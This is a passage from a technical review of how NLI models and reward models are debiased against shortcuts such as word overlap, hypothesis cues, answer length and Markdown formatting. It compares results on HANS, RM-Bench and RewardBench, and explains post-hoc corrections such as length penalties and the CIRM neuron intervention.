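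- Swapped sentences, where the premise and hypothesis trade places. A contradiction must remain one, and no other pair may become one.
- Length mismatch, a stress test for reliance on sentence length.

The table gives the median of three runs for reweighting by 1 − b(y) and for the product of experts. "Other datasets" is the average score on four general inference datasets.

| Score (%) | Ordinary | Overlap, reweighting | Overlap, product | Hypothesis, reweighting | Hypothesis, product | Length, reweighting | Length, product |
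|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
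| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Other datasets | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

Debiasing for overlap raised the HANS score by 5.4 points with reweighting and 7.2 with the product. No other target produced a comparable gain on its own tests. Liu and colleagues write that each correction improved scores on the matching challenge sets, but the hypothesis product slightly lowered scores on both of its matching sets, from 72.2% to 71.8% on SNLI-hard and from 73.9% to 73.0% on surface patterns. The length corrections gained half a point or less on length mismatch.

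The seven challenge sets give 34 off-target results, if SNLI-hard and surface patterns both count as tests of hypothesis cues. Of these, 20 are losses, 13 are gains and one is no change. More than half are changes of a point or less. All six corrections lowered the average on the other datasets.

Some of the larger changes are probably real. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.9 points on HANS between runs of ordinary BERT. With that much variation, the difference between two medians, each taken over three runs, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The overlap gains on HANS and the losses of 4.3 and 6.9 points from debiasing for length are well above that. The 1.9-point gain from reweighting for hypothesis cues is about the size of the standard error, so it could be noise.

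The length result is hard to explain. A classifier that is right 41% of the time should give most labels a probability near one third, so debiasing with it should hardly change the training. Yet MNLI accuracy also fell by about three points, more than the 1.2-point range across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of ordinary BERT. The direction of the change on HANS is also odd. Short hypotheses are a sign of entailment, at least in SNLI, so a model that relied less on length might be expected to accept fewer of the short hypotheses in HANS. Something else in the training may have differed.

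The drop on surface patterns after debiasing for overlap is easier to explain. It is only about 14 pairs with the product, but reweighting produced nearly the same drop. Once training discourages relying on overlap, other cues can become more useful for reducing the training loss. Negation is a likely one, because it often marks exceptions to the overlap rule and is also a hypothesis cue. This explanation fits the figures, but none of these studies tested it directly.

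### Debiasing for hypothesis cues and HANS

He and colleagues provide the best evidence that debiasing for one shortcut can help with others. They trained BERT in a product with a hypothesis-only model, which cannot detect overlap between premise and hypothesis. BERT's F1 on non-entailed HANS pairs still rose from 7.8 to 79.8 for lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 23.7 for subsequence, and from 11.9 to 40.8 for constituent. Overall HANS accuracy, converted from the F1 scores, rose from about 52% to 67%, close to the roughly 69% they got by debiasing with overlap features.

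Three other groups ran a similar comparison and found a much smaller effect. One of these groups, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), averaged its results over ten runs in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*.

| BERT debiased for hypothesis cues | HANS, ordinary (%) | HANS, debiased (%) |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, product (converted from F1) | 52 | 67 |
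| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, reweighting | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, product | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| Clark and colleagues, product | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The ten-run result is the strongest evidence. Debiasing clearly had an effect in that experiment, since the MNLI-hard score rose from 75.6% to 79.8% and in-distribution accuracy fell by more than seven points. However, the score on HANS rose by only 1.2 points.

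Much of the large gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues' ordinary BERT got only about 4% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, an unusually low score, and the debiased one got about 69%. If the ordinary run had reached 49%, the average that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured, the gain on these pairs would have been 20 points instead of 65. But chance cannot easily explain the whole gain, since none of McCoy and colleagues' 100 ordinary runs exceeded 55%. Accuracy also rose by roughly 14 points on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 20 points on the non-entailed constituent pairs, and scores on both varied less between runs. The debiased model's longer training may explain part of the gain that chance does not.

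Debiasing for overlap shows little sign of helping with the hypothesis-only shortcut either. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased for overlap, accuracy on MNLI-hard rose by 0.4 points with product of experts (standard deviation 0.3) and by 0.1 points with the focal loss (standard deviation 0.6).

### When two tests measure the same shortcut

The gain on lexical inference after debiasing for overlap, from 85.6% to 87.8%, may come from reduced reliance on overlap itself, so it may not be another counterexample. The two sentences in a test pair usually share most of their words, and many pairs are contradictions because of a single changed word. A model that treats overlap as a sign of entailment would get those contradictions wrong. With nearly 10,000 test pairs, the gain is unlikely to come from the choice of pairs, although variation between training runs could still contribute.

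A model can also improve on one test of a shortcut but not on another. He and colleagues scored their models on a stress test that adds phrases such as "true is true" to MNLI pairs. This lowers word overlap without changing the label, so a model that relies on overlap should miss entailments. Ordinary BERT had an F1 of 19.2 for entailment. Debiasing with overlap features, which had helped a lot on HANS, lowered it to 15.0, while debiasing for hypothesis cues raised it to 27.5. He and colleagues note that the odd phrases may affect a model in other ways, so this is an imperfect test of overlap.

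Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, found the same kind of gap when they changed the training data. They studied a recurrent network's tendency to answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains words like "not" or "never". They used a stress test with added phrases like "and false is not true", and a set of natural MNLI pairs containing such words, half of them contradictions. The figures below cover only the pairs in each test that are not contradictions.

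| Accuracy where the cue misleads (%) | Stress test | Natural pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| 500 synthetic pairs added | 65.8 | 45.7 |
| 50,000 synthetic pairs added | 68.4 | 47.1 |
| 50,000 repeated natural counterexamples added | 42.1 | 47.9 |

Training on 500 synthetic pairs raised the stress test score by 27 points and did not change accuracy on natural pairs. The network had learned to ignore the added phrase, so the gain addressed only part of the shortcut.

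### Combining several corrections

If each correction mostly affects its own shortcut, a natural next step is to combine several. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to do this with their corrections for overlap, hypothesis cues and length. They multiplied the three weights for each training pair, multiplied the predictions of all three bias-only models into one product of experts, or trained three separate reweighted models and combined their answers at test time.

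| Score (%) | Ordinary | Multiplied weights | Joint product | Ensemble of separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
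| Other datasets | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights or predictions of several bias-only models within one training run weakens the training signal further. If two bias-only models each give the true label a probability of 0.9, the example's weight falls from 0.1 with one model to 0.01 with both. In the joint product, the push on the true label in the earlier worked example drops from 0.053 to 0.003. The bias-only models also share information, because a model that reads the hypothesis can judge its length, and the product counts the shared information twice.

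Using a separate model for each shortcut avoids both problems. Each model loses signal only on the pairs that its own shortcut solves, and the others can still learn from those pairs. The ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS, better than any of its members (69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%), without a loss on MNLI. But it did not improve on every test, and it requires running three models at test time.

Ensembles often do better than single models even without debiasing, and the study included no ensemble of three ordinary BERT models for comparison. The closest control is an experiment with RoBERTa-large trained on four merged datasets, where combining three models without debiasing changed the HANS score from 79.6% to 77.5% and the MNLI score from 90.4% to 90.6%. This suggests that ensembling alone doesn't reliably raise HANS scores, but the models and data differ too much from those in the BERT experiment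 to be sure.

However, a joint product can work. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the same formula with just two bias-only models, one for hypothesis cues and one for overlap and similarity features.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI mismatched | MNLI-hard mismatched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 ± 1.9 |
| Product, hypothesis cues | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Product, overlap | 84.6 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 66.3 ± 0.6 |
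| Product, both | 84.4 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 68.0 ± 1.2 |
| Focal loss, hypothesis cues | 84.9 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| Focal loss, overlap | 84.3 | 77.7 ± 0.6 | 69.3 ± 0.2 |
| Focal loss, both | 84.5 | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 69.1 ± 0.7 |

The joint models kept most of the gain from each separate correction and lost almost no in-distribution accuracy. The poor results of Liu and colleagues' joint methods may therefore be due more to the length correction, which lowered HANS accuracy even when used alone, than to combining corrections. As usual, the HANS gains came from non-entailed pairs. With the focal loss aimed at overlap, accuracy on those pairs rose from about 25% to 49%, while accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 90%.

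### Methods that do not name the shortcut

Researchers can also use a bias-only model that learns several shortcuts at once. Sanh and colleagues used TinyBERT, which does this because it is small. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) instead used a full-size BERT trained on very little data.

They got the idea from an experiment with a planted shortcut. They added a code representing a label to 30% of the MNLI hypotheses, and the code matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those pairs. Early in training, BERT scored about 100% on test pairs with the right code and close to 0% on pairs with a wrong one, so it had learned the shortcut before almost anything else. For real MNLI data, they trained the bias-only BERT on 2,000 pairs for three passes and used its predictions on the remaining pairs to debias a second BERT.

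Ten such bias-only models learned both of the usual shortcuts. They were 79–85% accurate on pairs that an overlap classifier solved and 56–59% accurate on the rest. On pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier solved, they were 72–77% accurate, compared with 48–50% on the rest.

| HANS accuracy (%) | Overlap known in advance | Self-debiasing | Self-debiasing with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
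| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

For comparison, ordinary BERT scored 61.5%, so knowing the shortcut in advance brought little advantage on HANS. It did help in-distribution, since without annealing the self-debiased product scored 2.2 points lower on MNLI than the product aimed at overlap. One likely reason is that Utama and colleagues deliberately chose bias-only models that were right on 60–70% of unseen pairs but more than 90% confident in most predictions. According to Xiong and colleagues' analysis, that much overconfidence leads to overcorrection.

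Annealing gradually weakens the bias-only prediction during training by using b_t(k) ∝ b(k)^α, where α falls from 1 to 0.8. This recovered 1.2 points on MNLI for the product of experts. When Utama and colleagues let α fall to zero in a test on question pairs, the model went back to behaving as it does without debiasing, so it could still pick up the shortcut late in training.

In the mixed-capacity ensembles of Clark and colleagues, nobody trains the bias-only model beforehand. A small network that ignores word order and a BERT-base model learn together, with the loss

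L = −log e(y) − 0.2 · log b(y)

where e is their combined prediction and b the small network's. The second term encourages the small network to take over whatever simple patterns it can learn. To keep the two from learning the same thing, the method fits a small classifier to each network's output in every batch and combines the classifiers' predictions. Information present in both outputs would then count twice and make the combined prediction worse, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

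Over ten runs, this method raised accuracy on MNLI-hard from 75.6% to 77.6% and on HANS from 61.0% to 64.4%, and lowered in-distribution accuracy by one point. Methods that target one of the two shortcuts achieve larger gains on it, but here a single model improved on both test sets. The step that separates the two networks contributed only about 0.3 points on MNLI-hard and 0.2 on HANS. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 with the help of challenge data for several tasks, though not HANS.

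Zhou and Bansal also used a network that ignores word order, but removed its contribution geometrically. If G is the output computed from that network alone and A the output computed from both networks, they trained on

A′ = A − G(GᵀG)⁻¹GᵀA

which is the part of A that no linear combination of the columns of G can reproduce. On natural pairs where the cue misleads, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.3% for contradiction words and from 59.4% to 69.3% for overlap. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about two points or less. Overall accuracy on the balanced overlap test nevertheless fell from 76.3% to 75.1%, which implies a loss of about 12 points on entailed pairs. The improvement on both shortcuts isn't really an off-target effect, since a network that sees the words of both sentences can represent both cues.

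### Training on challenge examples

In *SMoA*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), a different team from that of the 2020 study, trained directly on examples that contradict known shortcuts. They took a RoBERTa-base model already trained on MNLI and continued training it on one of three sets: MNLI pairs that are hard to label from the hypothesis alone, MNLI pairs with misleading words, or HANS examples.

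| Accuracy (%) | No further training | Hypothesis-hard pairs | Misleading-word pairs | HANS examples | SMoA, all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Surface patterns | 79.5 | 86.0 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 84.4 |
| HANS | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.5 | 87.3 | 86.9 |
| Misleading words | 71.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 77.7 |
| Stress tests | 72.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
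| MNLI | 87.4 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 85.2 |

Training on either set of hard MNLI pairs raised the HANS score by three or four points, though neither set contains HANS examples. Training on HANS lowered every other challenge score in the table. Models may learn something more general from natural hard pairs than from pairs built from templates, but the table doesn't include the spread between runs, which is needed to interpret differences of this size on HANS.

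SMoA keeps the original model fixed and inserts small trainable layers called adapters, which make up about 3.6% of the total parameters. Each position has five adapters, and a gate chooses two of them for each input. Trained on all three sets, SMoA beat ordinary RoBERTa on three of the five challenge scores above. Its HANS score does not count as an off-target gain because its training data included HANS examples. A majority vote of the three separately trained models reached only 77.6% on HANS, probably because the two models trained without HANS could outvote the one trained on it.

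### Other inference datasets

Other datasets give a broader check because they contain different mixtures of shortcuts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve datasets. On the ten that were not parts of MNLI, the focal loss scored an average of 1.2 points higher than ordinary training, and the product scored 1.1 points higher. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 points. Neither method improved results on MNLI, which they had expected because the writing habits in MNLI resemble those in SNLI. Both average gains were smaller than those on SNLI-hard, where the focal loss gained 2.5 points and the product 1.6.

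Gains on all ten datasets are hard to dismiss, but the comparison gives the debiased models an unfair advantage. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the debiasing strength separately for each dataset, from seven values, using that dataset's development data. Ordinary training has no such setting. Picking the best of several runs can raise the test score even if debiasing does nothing, because a run that happens to do well on the development data will often do well on the test data too.

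Utama and colleagues tested transfer without tuning for each dataset. Confidence regularization aimed at overlap raised scores by 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail, but lowered them by 0.5 on RTE and 0.6 on the GLUE diagnostic set. The self-debiased version raised scores on all four, by 1.1 points on average. These results favour broader bias-only models, although several of the differences are half a point or less.

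Changes that target no particular shortcut can help more. In tests by Liu and colleagues, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base raised all seven challenge scores in their general benchmark and the average from 72.4% to 77.8%. Adding machine-generated paraphrases of the MNLI hypotheses raised BERT's average by 0.9 points and its HANS score by 2.7.

Large, repeatable gains have appeared mainly, though not only, on tests where the bias-only model's features give the wrong answer. Scores on other tests usually rose or fell by no more than a point or two. A broader bias-only model can extend the gains to more shortcuts, but even for a single shortcut, a method that succeeds on one challenge set may not succeed on another.

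## What the same trade-off would look like on a preference benchmark

If reward models follow the same pattern as NLI models, debiasing them for length or formatting should lower accuracy on ordinary preference pairs and raise it on conflicting pairs, where the better answer is the shorter or plainer one. Checking this requires several measurements, most of which have a counterpart in the NLI experiments.

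| What the shortcut does | NLI test | Reward model test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label as well as in training | MNLI development or test data | Held-out pairs from the reward model's own preference data |
| Points to the right answer | Entailed half of HANS | Agreeing pairs |
| Points to the wrong answer | Non-entailed half of HANS | Conflicting pairs |
| Points to neither answer | None in HANS | Pairs of answers in the same style |

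### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

Many papers on reward models don't report accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection, partly because newer preference datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar have no test set (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). Older datasets have one, but accuracy there reaches only roughly 60–70% because annotators disagree. Small losses therefore matter more than on MNLI. If the ceiling is 65% and guessing gets 50%, a two-point drop is about an eighth of what a model can gain over guessing.

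Papers usually report scores on separate benchmarks instead. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The prompts fall into four sections:

- Chat (358) mostly compares answers from a strong and a weak model.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and answers that differ subtly.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers refusals to harmful requests and real answers to harmless ones.
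- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code and mathematics with faulty versions.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages scores on the test sets of older preference collections. It is the closest RewardBench comes to an in-distribution test, but only for reward models trained on those collections. Lambert's group gave it half the weight of each other section, partly because the labels are noisy.

RewardBench is also not neutral about length, because its designers aimed for better answers that were about as long as the worse ones or shorter. A model could therefore improve on it by losing a preference for length while agreeing less often with its own raters. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the data into agreeing pairs, where the preferred answer is longer, and conflicting pairs, where it is shorter. FsfairX,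 an open reward model built on Llama 3, got 95.1% of the agreeing pairs right and 77.9% of the conflicting ones. Such splits can be tiny. For bold text, every model tested scored exactly 66.67% or 100% on the conflicting pairs, which suggests there were only about three.

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 1,865 prompts rather than extending the old benchmark. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users of chat systems. In most of the benchmark, the reward model picks one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The six domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Ties questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every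 wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one correct answer over another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 ties questions count as much as the 495 on staying on topic.

Malik and colleagues chose to test correctness instead of human preference, which they consider too subjective a target. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that a stable score on RewardBench 2 doesn't show that a debiased model still predicts what its raters chose. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) include a large set of human preferences in PPE, the benchmark they present in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. But those preferences come from public comparisons of chatbots, so for most reward models they too are separate from the preferences the model was trained on.

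The benchmarks rank reward models in much the same order. Across 17 models that Malik's group trained, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench and 0.89 with PPE's human preferences. But those models differed in general ability, which raises or lowers all the scores together. A style correction changes how a model treats one feature, and it could easily raise the model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

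### How RM-Bench separates style from content

RM-Bench is the closest equivalent to HANS for reward models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built it because, when a benchmark compares a strong model's answers with a weak model's, a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style.

1. They collected prompts in four domains. Their table of the final data lists 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for mathematics and 441 for safety.
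2. For each prompt, they obtained a right and a wrong answer, in most cases both from GPT-4o. In chat, they induced the model to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. In code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right and a wrong one. For harmful requests, the right answer is a refusal and the wrong one comes from an uncensored model.
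3. These answers were detailed and used Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one.
4. They paired each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong versions, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.
5. They grouped the comparisons by which answer had the richer style.

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
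|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy split therefore contains agreeing pairs, the Hard split contains conflicting pairs, and the Normal split contains pairs whose two responses have the same style. Each split has three of the nine comparisons. The overall score is the average of the three splits, with the four domains weighted equally.

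The next table gives results for reward models without any added correction. The INF-ORM results come from Shinoda and colleagues, and the others come from the original 2024 study.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 |
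| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 40.4 |

Skywork had the best overall score in 2024 but did worse than guessing on Hard. Among the top 20 models, BTRM had the highest Easy score and the second-lowest Hard score, so a high Easy score can come from the shortcut.

A simple formula shows why Normal is the best guide to whether a model's judgement of content has changed. Suppose the reward is a content score c plus a bonus for style, where f is the amount of the style feature and λ is the weight the model gives it. For a right answer a and a wrong answer b, the difference in reward is:

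r(a) − r(b) = [c(a) − c(b)] + λ · [f(a) − f(b)]

In Normal pairs, f(a) and f(b) are about equal, so the second term disappears. The term favours the right answer in Easy pairs and the wrong one in Hard pairs. Reducing λ therefore lowers accuracy on Easy pairs, raises it on Hard pairs and leaves it unchanged on Normal pairs, while a better or worse judgement of content changes all three. On HANS, every pair has full word overlap, so separating a change of threshold from better reading needed an indirect measure like d′.

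In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, a reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

In chat and safety, wrong answers are somewhat longer than right ones even within a style. Detailed chat answers, for example, average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong. A model that stops rewarding length might therefore gain a little on "Normal" without judging content any better. In code and mathematics the lengths are nearly equal. Concise right answers in chat average 40 tokens, less than a tenth of the length of the Markdown versions, while in code the concise versions average 503 tokens and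 the Markdown versions 664. "Hard" is therefore a much stronger test of length preference in chat than in code.

### Whether a fall on Easy is a loss

Researchers disagree about whether lower accuracy on Easy is a cost. Shinoda and colleagues count it as one, and connect it to the trade-off that Utama and colleagues described for NLI. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) makes it part of the goal by defining debiasing as doing worse on Easy and better on Hard.

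The argument for the second view is that the shortcut inflates the Easy score. If Skywork gave style no weight and judged content as before, the formula implies that all three of its scores would be close to its Normal score of 74.7%. Easy would fall by about 14 points and Hard would rise by about 28. The fall in Easy would not mean that the model judged content worse, since it had been getting those pairs right because of their style. A method that removes a strong style preference will therefore lower the Easy score unless it also improves the judgement of content, which should then raise the Normal score.

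On the other hand, each lost pair is still a mistake, because the reward model now scores a wrong answer above a right one. Someone who uses it to choose among several answers will get more wrong ones whenever the right answers happen to be longer, even if the earlier successes were partly luck. I think the first argument is right about what the model has learned, and the second is right about how useful it is in practice, which depends on how common agreeing pairs are.

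Both views agree that a fall in the Easy score has gone too far when it drops below Normal. The model then does worse when the right answer has the richer style, so it has started to penalise style. SOLAR, a chat model that Liu, Yao and colleagues scored as a reward model, had this pattern without any debiasing. One of the length corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested produced it in FsfairX. Overcorrection can also push Hard above Normal, so it can look like success in a paper that reports only Hard. Similarly, a model that rejects nearly everything scores well on the non-entailed half of HANS.

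### Length as something raters want

Word overlap never makes a hypothesis follow from a premise, so annotators who labelled a pair as entailment because the sentences shared many words would be wrong. Preference labels only record what somebody preferred, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that length may be legitimate to reward, because longer answers can be more informative.

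RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better, even though someone who asks how a vaccine works may reasonably prefer 400 tokens with one minor error to a correct summary of 40 tokens. That suits a reward model meant to judge correctness, but one meant to predict raters' choices should keep some weight on length. Removing all of that weight would lower held-out accuracy even if the debiasing method did no other damage. This loss would reflect a change in what the model is supposed to predict.

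Raters can also mistake padding for thoroughness, and preference labels alone don't distinguish the two. Singhal and colleagues trained chat models with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. On questions from WebGPT, a dataset of long answers with human ratings, AI judges standing in for people preferred the trained model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with a normal reward model. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time. So length alone did not win the judges' preference there, and the training must have changed something else too. The AI judges may also have had a length preference of their own.

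### The break-even share

Whether a correction helps overall depends on the mix of pairs. Let q be the share of agreeing pairs, and leave out pairs in which the answers have the same style. Overall accuracy is q times the accuracy on agreeing pairs plus (1 − q) times the accuracy on conflicting pairs, so:

overall change = q · (change on agreeing) + (1 − q) · (change on conflicting)

If the correction loses some accuracy on agreeing pairs and gains some on conflicting ones, both written as positive numbers, the overall change is zero when q · loss = (1 − q) · gain. Solving for q gives the break-even share:

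q = gain / (gain + loss)

The correction raises overall accuracy when the share of agreeing pairs is below the break-even point and lowers it when the share is above that point. For example, a hypothetical correction that gains 12 points on conflicting pairs and loses 6 on agreeing ones breaks even when 12/18, or 66.7%, of pairs are agreeing. If 60% are agreeing, overall accuracy changes by 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 12 = +1.2 points.

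For length, Singhal and colleagues measured the share directly, as the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred (%) | Reward model accuracy (%) | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7 | 61.5 | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6 | 70 | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts asking for better and worse answers | 63.1 | 80 | 0.67 |

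At these shares, the gain on conflicting pairs must be about 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 times the loss on agreeing ones, respectively. The next table applies this to three invented corrections with the same gain.

| Gain on conflicting / loss on agreeing (points) | Break-even share (%) | Overall change, WebGPT | Overall change, Stack | Overall change, RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 6 | 66.7 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
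| 12 / 9 | 57.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| 12 / 12 | 50.0 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −3.1 |

The last row affects how to read RM-Bench. The benchmark's overall score counts Easy and Hard equally, which in effect sets q at 50%. A correction that leaves the overall and Normal scores unchanged may still lower accuracy on preference data where the longer answer wins more than half the time.

The trade-off should nevertheless be milder than for word overlap in NLI. McCoy and colleagues found that about 89% of the MNLI training pairs with full word overlap were entailments, so q is about 89% there, and a correction would need to gain more than eight points on the exceptions for every point it lost on the entailments. Length is a much weaker guide to preference, and the reward models in Singhal's study seem to have relied on it too much. Their rewards correlated strongly with length, and most of their confident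 mistakes favored the longer response. Correcting this overreliance could raise accuracy even on ordinary held-out pairs.

The 56–63% range comes from only three datasets, and only WebGPT, which has the lowest share, reflects the choices of paid raters. In RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers following different instructions, so the 63.1% mostly reflects how that model writes when told to be helpful or unhelpful. The share for heavy formatting may be quite different.

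The rule also leaves out same-style pairs. If they make up a share s of the data, the full change is s times the change on those pairs plus (1 − s) times the result above, so even a small drop in Normal accuracy can cancel a gain elsewhere. More seriously, RM-Bench's gains and losses may not hold for natural pairs. Few raters choose between a 40-token summary and a 400-token version of the same answer with headings. Where two answers differ by 20 tokens, removing a length preference would change far fewer decisions, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

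The value of q also changes once a chat model is trained against the reward. In Singhal's WebGPT experiment, this training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens, and longer answers accounted for about 98% of the increase in reward. The share of agreeing pairs in the original preference data is a poor guide to answers like those.

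## Reward models corrected after training

Correcting a finished reward model requires no new preference data or retraining. A correction can adjust the model's score or change its activations before it computes the score. Shinoda and colleagues compared three such corrections on the same two reward models, and claim that their own method, CIRM, avoids the trade-off known from NLI.

### Corrections to the score

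The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character in the answer:

r′(x) = r(x) − α · |x|

Here |x| is the length of the answer x in characters, and researchers often set α to 0.001. An answer 600 characters longer than its rival then loses 0.6 points relative to it. If the two had equal scores before the penalty, the Bradley-Terry formula now gives the shorter one a 65% chance of being preferred. But reward models score on very different scales, so the same α can be too strong for one model and too weak for another. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) found that this penalty made no difference for most of the chat models it scored as reward models, because their scores were so large.

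Their own method estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. It assumes that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length, r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|). A local regression then estimates the bonus:

1. For each answer, find the scored answers closest to it in length. On RewardBench, this neighbourhood was 90% of all answers, and on larger datasets a third.
2. Give each neighbour a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length from the answer and D is the largest such difference in the neighbourhood.
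3. Fit a straight line of reward against length with these weights, and read off its value at the answer's own length.
4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the fitted curve.
5. Subtract the fitted value from the answer's score.

The procedure uses no preference labels and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the 5,970 test answers, so the correction depends on which answers are in the test.

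The correction also depends on the assumption that longer answers are, on average, as good as shorter ones. If they are better, the regression removes the legitimate difference in reward along with the bias.

Across 33 reward models, local regression raised the RewardBench score by about 2.9 points on average, and by 3.11 when the researchers applied the length penalty first. With the regression alone, five models lost accuracy, by about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. With the penalty alone, it fell only to 0.21, partly because the penalty made some models favour short answers.

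Part of the gain comes from RewardBench itself, where the shorter answer is the right choice in 60% of pairs, and in 90% of pairs in the Chat Hard section. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the fitted curve by a constant before subtracting it, a constant of 1.4 scored best. The highest scores therefore went to models that had been corrected past neutrality, so that they favoured short answers.

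### Replacing neuron activations

CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models) works inside the model and targets five features at once: length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt.

1. Run the reward model on 500 RewardBench examples and record the activation of every neuron after the last token.
2. For each feature, compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the feature. Select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest.
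3. Compute each selected neuron's median activation over the same examples.
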